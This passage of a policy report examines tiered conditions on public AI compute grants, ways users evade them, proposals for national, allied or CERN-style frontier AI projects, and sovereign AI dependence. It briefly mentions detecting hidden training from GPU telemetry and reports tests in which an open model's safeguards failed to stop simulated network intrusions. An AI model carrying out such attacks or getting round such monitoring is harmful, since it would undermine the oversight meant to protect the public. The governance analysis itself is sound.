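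Governments have only partly adopted the proposal. The American pilot includes donated credits for commercial models. UKRI's *AI Open Access call* offers time on Isambard-AI but no money, so a winner who also needs to study a closed model must pay for access with other funds.

### Stricter review for larger requests

Heim and Anderljung (2022), in *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, proposed "tiered access", which ties users' duties to the size of their grants. Users with small grants would describe their project, sign a code of conduct and face spot checks. Those with large grants might also have to follow official guidance on managing risk, submit to outside audits or red-teaming, and agree on how they would release the model. Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, recommended the same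 approach for Britain's AI Research Resource.

Heim and Anderljung chose compute as the trigger because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and more capable models have more uses, good and bad. Compute is also easy to measure, whereas data quality has no agreed measure. A developer's stated purpose is a weaker guide to risk, since others can turn a drug-discovery tool into one for designing toxic substances.

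The table illustrates a possible three-tier scheme. No programme uses these thresholds. The training compute figures assume 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, as before.

| Tier | GPU-hours per project | Training compute that this allows | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Up to 20,000 | Up to 3 × 10²² FLOP | Short description, code of conduct, spot checks |
| Standard | 20,000 to 500,000 | Up to 7 × 10²³ FLOP | Checks on identity and ownership, written risk assessment |
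| Strict | More than 500,000 | More than 7 × 10²³ FLOP | Outside tests for dangerous abilities, protection of the weights, agreed plan for release |

This scheme suits small studies. A student who tests a downloadable model on 100,000 questions needs about 80 GPU-hours, worth $160. Under the light tier, the student can start within days, while a full risk review would cost more than the computing.

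A large open model is a harder case. Apertus 70B took about 6 million GPU-hours, so a similar project would be far into the strict tier. Outside tests before publication make sense, because nobody can recall weights once they have been downloaded, and the tests would use a tiny fraction of the compute budget. But the tests would probably reveal little to worry about, since Apertus was well behind models that anyone could already download. Reviewers should therefore ask what a new model adds to what freely available models can already do, and approve it quickly if it adds very little.

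The scheme works worst for research on dangerous capabilities. Suppose a team wants to fine-tune a downloadable model to break into computer networks, to learn how much it could help a criminal. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes about 290 GPU-hours, so this project would get the same light treatment as the student's. Heim and Anderljung saw part of this problem and suggested stricter rules for high-risk fields, with lower thresholds where leading models need less compute, as in protein folding. A workable scheme would also send any project on cyberattacks, dangerous biology or removing a model's safeguards, whatever its size, to specialists who could require the team to use isolated machines and keep the weights private. The AI Security Institute, which has reserved capacity, may be a better place for such work than a general research programme.

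The thresholds are also hard to choose. Heim and Anderljung suggested starting from a fraction of the compute used to train the most advanced models. If the frontier is at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 1% of it is 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 3.5 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI. The largest British grant is less than half of that, so a 1% threshold would exempt every project. A much lower threshold, like the one in the table, covers projects far below the frontier. That may still be worthwhile for spreading good habits, but it does little to control the most dangerous models.

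### What programmes require today

Anyone who uses Isambard-AI for research must accept the University of Bristol's *Access Terms*. The table compares British practice with the proposals.

| Subject | GovAI researchers' proposals | British practice |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Users describe their plans | Users may run only the project they described |
| Checks on use | Spot checks | The university can demand information, stop programs and suspend users |
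| Risk | Stricter review for larger grants | Assessors consider ethics and responsible research as one criterion among several |
| Dangerous abilities | Outside audits or red-teaming for large projects | The main terms require no tests |
| Publication | Controlled access for particularly capable models | Users must make their results public |

Britain has most of the powers it would need for a light tier, but little of the strict tier is in place. Reviewers look more closely at applications for larger grants, mainly to check whether the applicant can make good use of them. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, for example, asked applicants to show that they had used GPUs before and that their research depended on getting more. The security rules mostly concern export controls, foreign collaborators and confidential data, and would not necessarily stop a user from publishing a dangerous model.

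The rule on publication even works against structured access. The university's terms require users to share useful results with the public and forbid commercial use, but they don't mention model weights. (Start-ups that get hours through Sovereign AI presumably have different terms.) Public First's *Capability, control and growth* proposes going further by giving British open-source developers preferential access to compute. Openness is a good default for most projects because it lets other researchers check and reuse work that taxpayers have funded. But for the few models that might be dangerous, the provider would need to see test results before the duty to publish applied.

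On a route offering 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours, UKRI (2025) held back the full award until a project had proved feasible and scalable. A provider could apply the same rule to safety by releasing half the hours, testing the partly trained model, and releasing the rest only if it passes. Testing before training ends is important because once a user has copied the finished weights and left, the provider can only sue or refuse the next application.

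UKRI also used a lottery to choose among some of the applications that reviewers had rated highly. This makes selection a weaker tool for steering research, because chance decides between good projects, but it lets evaluators fairly compare the winners with equally promising applicants who lost.

### Sharing the returns

A government can also ask for a share of the money its compute helps to earn. Sovereign AI does this through its venture fund, not its compute grants. Boardwave, a network for software executives, says the unit buys its stakes on commercial terms, up to £20 million each, and expects a return for taxpayers. The unit's offer includes a right of first refusal on later funding, which could let the public put more money into the companies that do well (Kaura, 2026, *Sovereign AI Unit opens for business*).

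*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a fraction of the royalties from discoveries made on state-funded compute back into public compute, so that its funding could grow as those discoveries succeed. But a drug may depend on years of laboratory work as well as a few thousand GPU-hours, and the state and the drug's developers would have to agree on how much of its value came from the computing. British academics currently face no such claim, because the University of Bristol takes no rights over users' work and instead asks them to share their results.

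A claim on returns affects who benefits more than it affects what people build. It may even steer a programme the wrong way, since officials who need a profit will prefer a promising sales tool to a safety test that nobody will buy. It can also put off the strongest applicants, because a start-up that expects to become very valuable would rather pay $2 million for a million GPU-hours than give up shares that might later be worth far more.

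### Ways around the conditions

Users can avoid a size threshold by splitting a request. UKRI set no limit on the number of applications from one organisation for its 50,000 to 150,000-hour grants. Four 150,000-hour grants would total 600,000 hours, enough to put a project in the strict tier of the illustration, but each grant alone would be in the standard tier. A developer can save a model when one grant ends and continue training it on the next. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises verifiers to assume that a cloud's many customers may all be working for one actor. A public operator can deal with much of this by adding up hours per model instead of per application and checking who owns the applicants.

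A public compute programme cannot count the hours its users run on private clouds. The chemistry start-up in the earlier example needed about 87,500 GPU-hours to train its model, which it could do openly on a public machine. Training the finished model on another billion tokens about toxic substances would take around 30 GPU-hours, or $60 on a private cloud. Whittlestone and colleagues wanted cloud companies to check the identity of customers who use very large amounts of compute, much as banks check theirs. Those checks would make a large training run harder to hide but would not catch a $60 job.

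Declared purposes are also hard to verify. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews ways to recognise AI training from a computer's activity. Power use alone cannot distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and in April the review found no systematic tests of whether users could fool the classifiers. Two months later, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tested this using readings that Nvidia chips already provide. Its data covered 93 training jobs (59 of them disguised as something else), 40 inference jobs and 19 jobs unrelated to machine learning. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examined the electric current that an Nvidia H200 chip draws, including cases where someone had hidden training inside a job declared as serving users.

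These methods address whether a chip is training a model, but a public provider also needs to know what the model is being trained to do. Training a model to find software flaws so that engineers can fix them produces much the same signals as training it to exploit them. Someone has to look at the data, the code or the finished model to tell the two apart. The University of Bristol can ask users for such information, but frequent inspections would take skilled staff and would worry companies that want to protect their trade secrets.

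Public money may therefore support risky work, either unnoticed or with full approval. Sovereign AI's applicants include founders building frontier models and cybersecurity tools, both of which could do harm if misused. If such a company would have rented chips anyway, the grant adds little risk, and the conditions may make its work safer. If it could not have afforded them, the government has made the work possible and shares responsibility for the result. But that company also has the strongest reason to accept strict conditions.

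### Whom the conditions can bind

Academics depend most on public machines. In a study that the British government commissioned from the consultancy Technopolis, national facilities provided just under a third of academics' compute, while companies relied heavily on commercial clouds. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports these findings and an estimate that national programmes meet about 15% of Britain's demand for advanced compute. The study's survey probably over-represented people who already used the national machines. The 15% cannot be a share of all GPU-hours, because the same study estimates British demand at 33 to 40 billion GPU-hours a year, and Isambard-AI could supply only about 0.1% of that.

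Universities were also the heaviest users of the AI Research Resource in its first official evaluation, with 414 projects. A condition on access could change how most of those teams work, particularly the ones that need more chips than their university owns. For instance, a programme could require every team that trains a large model to publish a safety test, and few could get cheaper compute elsewhere.

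Start-ups are in between. One that has raised little money may accept outside tests and security rules in return for a million GPU-hours. After its next funding round, it can rent chips itself, and the conditions will not apply to its later models unless the original contract covered them.

Frontier developers have almost no reason to accept these conditions, because the largest British grant is worth about as much as OpenAI expects to spend on compute every half hour in 2026.

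## Should governments build frontier AI themselves?

Conditions on public compute bind only the developers who need it. A government that owned both a developer and its chips could set the safety rules, choose the research and decide who used the finished model, without waiting for a deal to review or an applicant to accept its terms.

Abu Dhabi's government has built a large model through a developer it owns, but on rented compute. In 2023 its Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, then one of the largest models that anyone could download. Hugging Face, which hosted the model, placed it between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The institute trained it on up to 4,096 chips rented from Amazon. Training the model's 180 billion parameters on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a hundredth of a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

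### A national project

Supporters of a national project compare frontier AI to nuclear weapons, which no government leaves to private companies. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at almost any mental task. Under the plan, the government would give AI and cloud companies long contracts and priority for supplies. The companies would keep their laboratories, so the plan was closer to buying weapons than to nationalisation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, partly because private laboratories could not keep out foreign spies.

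Some on the American left want public ownership for a different reason. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. A follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), rejects rescuing the owners and proposes sending them off with "$20 and bus fare". But the US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property, and OpenAI alone was reportedly valued at $1.25 trillion in November.

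Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers nationalisation very unlikely for these reasons, and adds that American governments have had little interest in owning companies for decades. The US government has since taken shares in Intel and many other companies, which weakens that last point, but holding a minority stake is very different from running a laboratory.

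Adam Thierer opposes any such control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He points out that every major technological revolution has brought calls for central management or state ownership in the name of safety, security or jobs. This pattern is a good reason to distrust the argument when it comes up again, but it doesn't show whether AI is more like the telephone or the atomic bomb.

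### A partnership of allies

Belfield's alternative is a public-private partnership led by the United States, with members such as Britain, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The model is the programme that built the F-35 fighter, in which allies shared the cost and got access according to what they paid. (Belfield admits that the F-35 is also notorious for overruns.)

The partners would begin with a pilot. They would promise to buy the next generation of AI chips before it went on sale, build a cluster in the United States and train one frontier model there. American security agencies would guard the site. Users in member countries could use the model through a central interface. Alternatively, the partnership could send the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country, as an enrichment plant ships low-enriched uranium to power stations under inspection.

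If the pilot went well, the partners would pay for a larger cluster every year or two. Private developers would not face a ban, but chip makers would sell their best chips first to the partnership, and perhaps eventually only to it, until the next generation arrived. A company that stayed outside could train smaller models or build on the partnership's. Belfield accepts that this would cut the number of Western frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one.

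The paper ranks private, national and allied projects on seven properties, where 1 is best.

| Property | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate: people accept it as fair and share the benefits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure: outsiders cannot steal the models | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe: no deployment without rigorous testing | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial: no harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful: little risk of provoking a conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
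| Not prone to misuse by its owner | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible: could actually happen | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The allied project ranks first on five of the seven properties, but these rankings are one researcher's judgements, and Belfield says the field has no consensus on them. The rankings also don't show how much the options differ, so an allied project might be slightly safer than a national one but vastly harder to set up. The other six properties also depend on feasibility, because a project that never happens has none of them.

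The high marks for legitimacy and restraint depend on how much say the allies would have. Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions and consult the allies, who would have the right to complain or leave. If a country left, the cluster would stay on American soil. The Netherlands and Taiwan would have more leverage because the project would need ASML's machines and TSMC's chips, but Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence. Belfield describes chips that would give allies more power by starting a large training run only after every member had approved it cryptographically. Engineers would first have to develop these chips, and Washington would have to accept that any member could veto a run.

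### A laboratory on the model of CERN

European countries founded CERN in 1954 to share particle accelerators that none of them could easily afford alone. Its convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. Several proposals call for a "CERN for AI", but they have little in common except that countries would share the cost.

One version would work on safety. Ho and colleagues, in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), discuss a joint project where researchers would get large amounts of compute and access to companies' models. The companies would still own and develop those models. They warn that the project could draw safety researchers away from the developers, where those researchers have the most influence on real systems.

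A European version aims for independence. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published a blueprint in *Building CERN for AI* (2025). Belfield mentions reports in 2024 that the European Commission was considering a CERN-inspired plan to spend €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years. The laboratory would own its models or publish them, and private developers would remain as competitors and partners.

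The most radical version, which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), would have one multinational body build the most advanced AI systems, under a global ban on such work elsewhere. This monopoly would end the race if it held. But nearly every country with enough chips would have to join or submit to inspection, and the inspectors would have to find any cluster that a government had hidden.

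Governments building frontier AI together would find CERN's openness harder to copy than its budget, because anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model, whereas a published measurement of a particle can't be used as a weapon. Belfield therefore thinks a joint frontier project with China, which takes part in some international physics projects, is neither feasible nor desirable.

### Open models without a race

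*Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, advises governments not to compete with the commercial laboratories. It recommends spending public money on open models, good data sets, shared software and the skills to use them in public services. It also recommends that governments provide compute only under conditions such as openness.

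Sieker and colleagues score projects on a six-step scale of "publicness", according to how open they are, whether they serve a public purpose and who controls them. Europe's AI factories are on the third step. The Allen Institute's OLMo is on the fifth, since it is fully open but was trained on Google's machines. Alia, a Spanish model that also covers the country's four co-official languages, is on the top step. A public research centre in Barcelona trained it on its own supercomputer, MareNostrum 5. The paper describes the top step as free from commercial dependencies, but MareNostrum 5 uses Nvidia chips.

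Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal of Vanderbilt University make a related case in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024). They want publicly owned and operated computing, data and models so that the state doesn't depend on a few contractors. They would also regulate private AI companies somewhat like public utilities.

The Bertelsmann plan rejects a race as unrealistic, yet it asks governments to maintain at least one "capstone model", permanently open and democratically governed, at or near the frontier. These positions are in tension because staying near the frontier means paying for much of what the leaders pay for. The plan acknowledges that such a model could soon be obsolete. A public body could save money by adapting the best model that someone else has released, but its capstone would then depend on a company in China or California continuing to give models away.

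The table shows how the proposals differ. Some leave details open, and the entries for the European laboratory are the most tentative.

| Proposal | Who would own the models | Who could use the compute | What would happen to private rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| National project | The government or its contractors | Project staff and government agencies | They join, sell up or get lower priority for supplies |
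| Allied partnership | The partnership, under American leadership | Project staff; licensed bodies run the finished models | They join or work with older chips |
| International safety laboratory | Companies keep theirs | Safety researchers | They continue, and lend their models |
| European laboratory | The laboratory, or everyone if it publishes them | European researchers | They continue as competitors and partners |
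| Exclusive world laboratory | The laboratory, for its member states | Its own staff | They may not build the most advanced systems |
| Public AI | Public bodies, under open licences | Researchers and developers who accept the conditions | They continue, with utility-style rules in the Vanderbilt version |

### Would a state project calm the race?

Companies race because one that falls behind may lose its customers or run out of cash. A single Western project wouldn't face that risk, and Belfield argues that with most of the world's best chips and researchers, it could take time for testing. But the allied plan also depends on keeping advanced chips from China, which would then have strong reason to race harder. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a rival would rather sabotage an American bid for dominance than let it succeed.

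Belfield replies that an allied project would frighten China less than a purely American one. A president could not easily plan a surprise attack with a new AI system if a dozen governments had to know about it, and the partners could show China edited versions of their risk assessments. The argument is plausible, but it rests on analogies with arms control, and no one has tested it with AI.

The effect on the race also depends on whether a public project replaces private ones or joins them. The national, allied and exclusive plans could reduce the number of competitors, while a European laboratory would add one. Presenting Europe's latest AI projects at a Paris conference in December 2026, President Macron said "we can win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026).

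### Security and speed

States are better at keeping secrets than start-ups. Belfield notes that in 2024 no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, so none could be expected to stop a criminal gang or a dishonest employee, let alone a foreign intelligence service. A national project could require security clearances, ban personal phones and have staff work in windowless rooms. But state control doesn't guarantee security. Klaus Fuchs passed the Manhattan Project's bomb designs to the Soviet Union despite strict wartime secrecy.

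The same precautions would slow the work and put off recruits, many of whom are foreign citizens. A government could impose the precautions on every frontier developer through a general law, without owning the developers, and Belfield recommends such a law too.

Open projects have the opposite problem, because they give their models away. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, a model with downloadable weights from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. In their tests, it broke into a simulated, weakly defended company network in one of ten attempts. A public capstone model would add much to that danger only if it were clearly stronger than Kimi K3.

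Public projects also tend to start late. Bidding for the EU's gigafactories has already slipped twice, and a partnership of a dozen governments would have more budgets to align. The Manhattan Project shows that a state can move extremely fast, but it had first claim on scarce materials, and officials hid its funding from Congress. A project answerable to several parliaments would probably be slower.

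### Who would check the owner?

Full ownership would deepen the conflict of interest that even a minority stake creates, because officials who found a dangerous fault would have to report their own programme. They would also control a tool that could help them watch or manipulate citizens, which is why Belfield ranks a national project last on misuse. Hadshar and Davidson, in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), tentatively conclude that merging the existing projects would be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate too much power.

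Defenders of state ownership can answer that a government is easier to hold to account than the companies that now have this power. Voters can remove it, courts can review its decisions and a legislature can hold hearings. These checks work only if voters, judges and legislators know what the government is doing. The Manhattan Project was kept secret even from the vice president, and an AI project under strict military secrecy might escape scrutiny in a similar way.

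An allied project would need public debate in several countries before it received any funding, and Belfield relies on that debate to expose bad plans. But shared control can blur responsibility, since each government can blame the others. Accountability is strongest under the public AI approach, which publishes its work and leaves other developers in place, so a mistake by one public body is easier to see and does less damage. However, this approach gives governments no authority over the private developers building the most powerful systems.

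### What governments have paid for

No government is known to be funding a laboratory on the scale of OpenAI or Anthropic. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which links the Energy Department's supercomputers and data with AI models, but its purpose is scientific discovery.

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), the closest thing to a CERN for AI, on 2 December 2026. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes a non-profit laboratory that will practise open science and pursue research too long-term for venture capital and too demanding for universities. It has more than €1 billion in initial funding. Private partners, including the German technology company Schwarz Digits and the American chip designer AMD, have committed €800 million of that over five years. The laboratory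 should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* (2026).

The private money comes to €160 million a year, which is what OpenAI expects to spend on compute in little more than a day. The seven countries also plan to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years. About 11,400 chips running without a break would supply that, roughly twice as many as Isambard-AI has. At the 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second assumed earlier for such chips, each year's hours would amount to:

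100 million × 3,600 × (4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take all of EFAI's compute for three and a half years, leaving none for experiments. Newer chips would shorten this, but EFAI clearly can't match the leading developers at large-scale training.

Telecompaper reports that the laboratory will work on frontier models, while the Élysée has promised that it will look beyond large language models. The budget suits the second aim much better. A small team could find a method that needs far less compute, and a few hundred million euros a year would be a cheap way to look for one. But if the method worked best at enormous scale, the companies with the most chips could copy it from the published papers.

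Smaller schemes rely on the same companies. In October the European Commission launched RAISE, which uses donations to give scientists access to AI tools and computing. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) lists Nvidia, Google DeepMind and the European company Mistral among the first donors.

### What sovereign AI still depends on

Governments often call such programmes "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country can build or run without relying on foreign suppliers. The *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tracks government-backed projects outside the United States and China. Its first version covered 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (2026), by one of the index's authors.

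Few countries have trained competitive models of their own. In August 2026 CNAS found that most of the model projects that disclosed a starting point had adapted a foreign model with downloadable weights. Three-fifths of those foreign models were American. Meta's Llama was the most common, with France's Mistral and Google's Gemma tied for second. The count excludes projects that did not disclose a starting point, and it treats a small experiment the same as a national programme.

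Dependence on chips is harder to avoid. CNAS reported in February 2026 that even data centres built and operated by local companies rely on advanced chips, frontier models and cloud systems that come from the United States or remain under its control. No country can avoid dependence completely. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026) points out that even the United States needs chips and chipmaking equipment from abroad.

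There is less evidence on capital, because the index sorts projects by compute, models and data, not by who paid. EFAI and the gigafactories both rely on private investors for most of their money, and AMD is one of EFAI's founding partners. It is also hard to tell whether dependence has fallen, because the index dates only from April 2026 and shows very little about where countries stood before their programmes began. Nothing in it suggests much progress on chips.

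A country that depends on a foreign model can suddenly lose access to it. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Companies and government offices in allied countries lost access without warning. Access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July.

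Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States could deny its GPS signal to others in a crisis, and that possibility was enough for Europe, Russia and China to spend tens of billions of dollars between them on their own systems. The comparison only partly supports the case for a European laboratory, because an adequate navigation system stays adequate for many years, unlike a frontier model.

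They therefore advise smaller countries to control how they run models rather than try to match the leaders in training. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 5.6 terabytes at 16-bit precision, so nine servers with eight H100s each could hold a copy that no foreign government could switch off. Running it for a whole civil service would take many more servers, but still far fewer than training a frontier model.

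The country would get a weaker model in exchange. On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, against 28.5 for the leading American models. The country would also depend on China for the next version. Beijing could tell Chinese developers to stop releasing weights. The copy on the government's servers would still work, but it would fall further behind the leading models.
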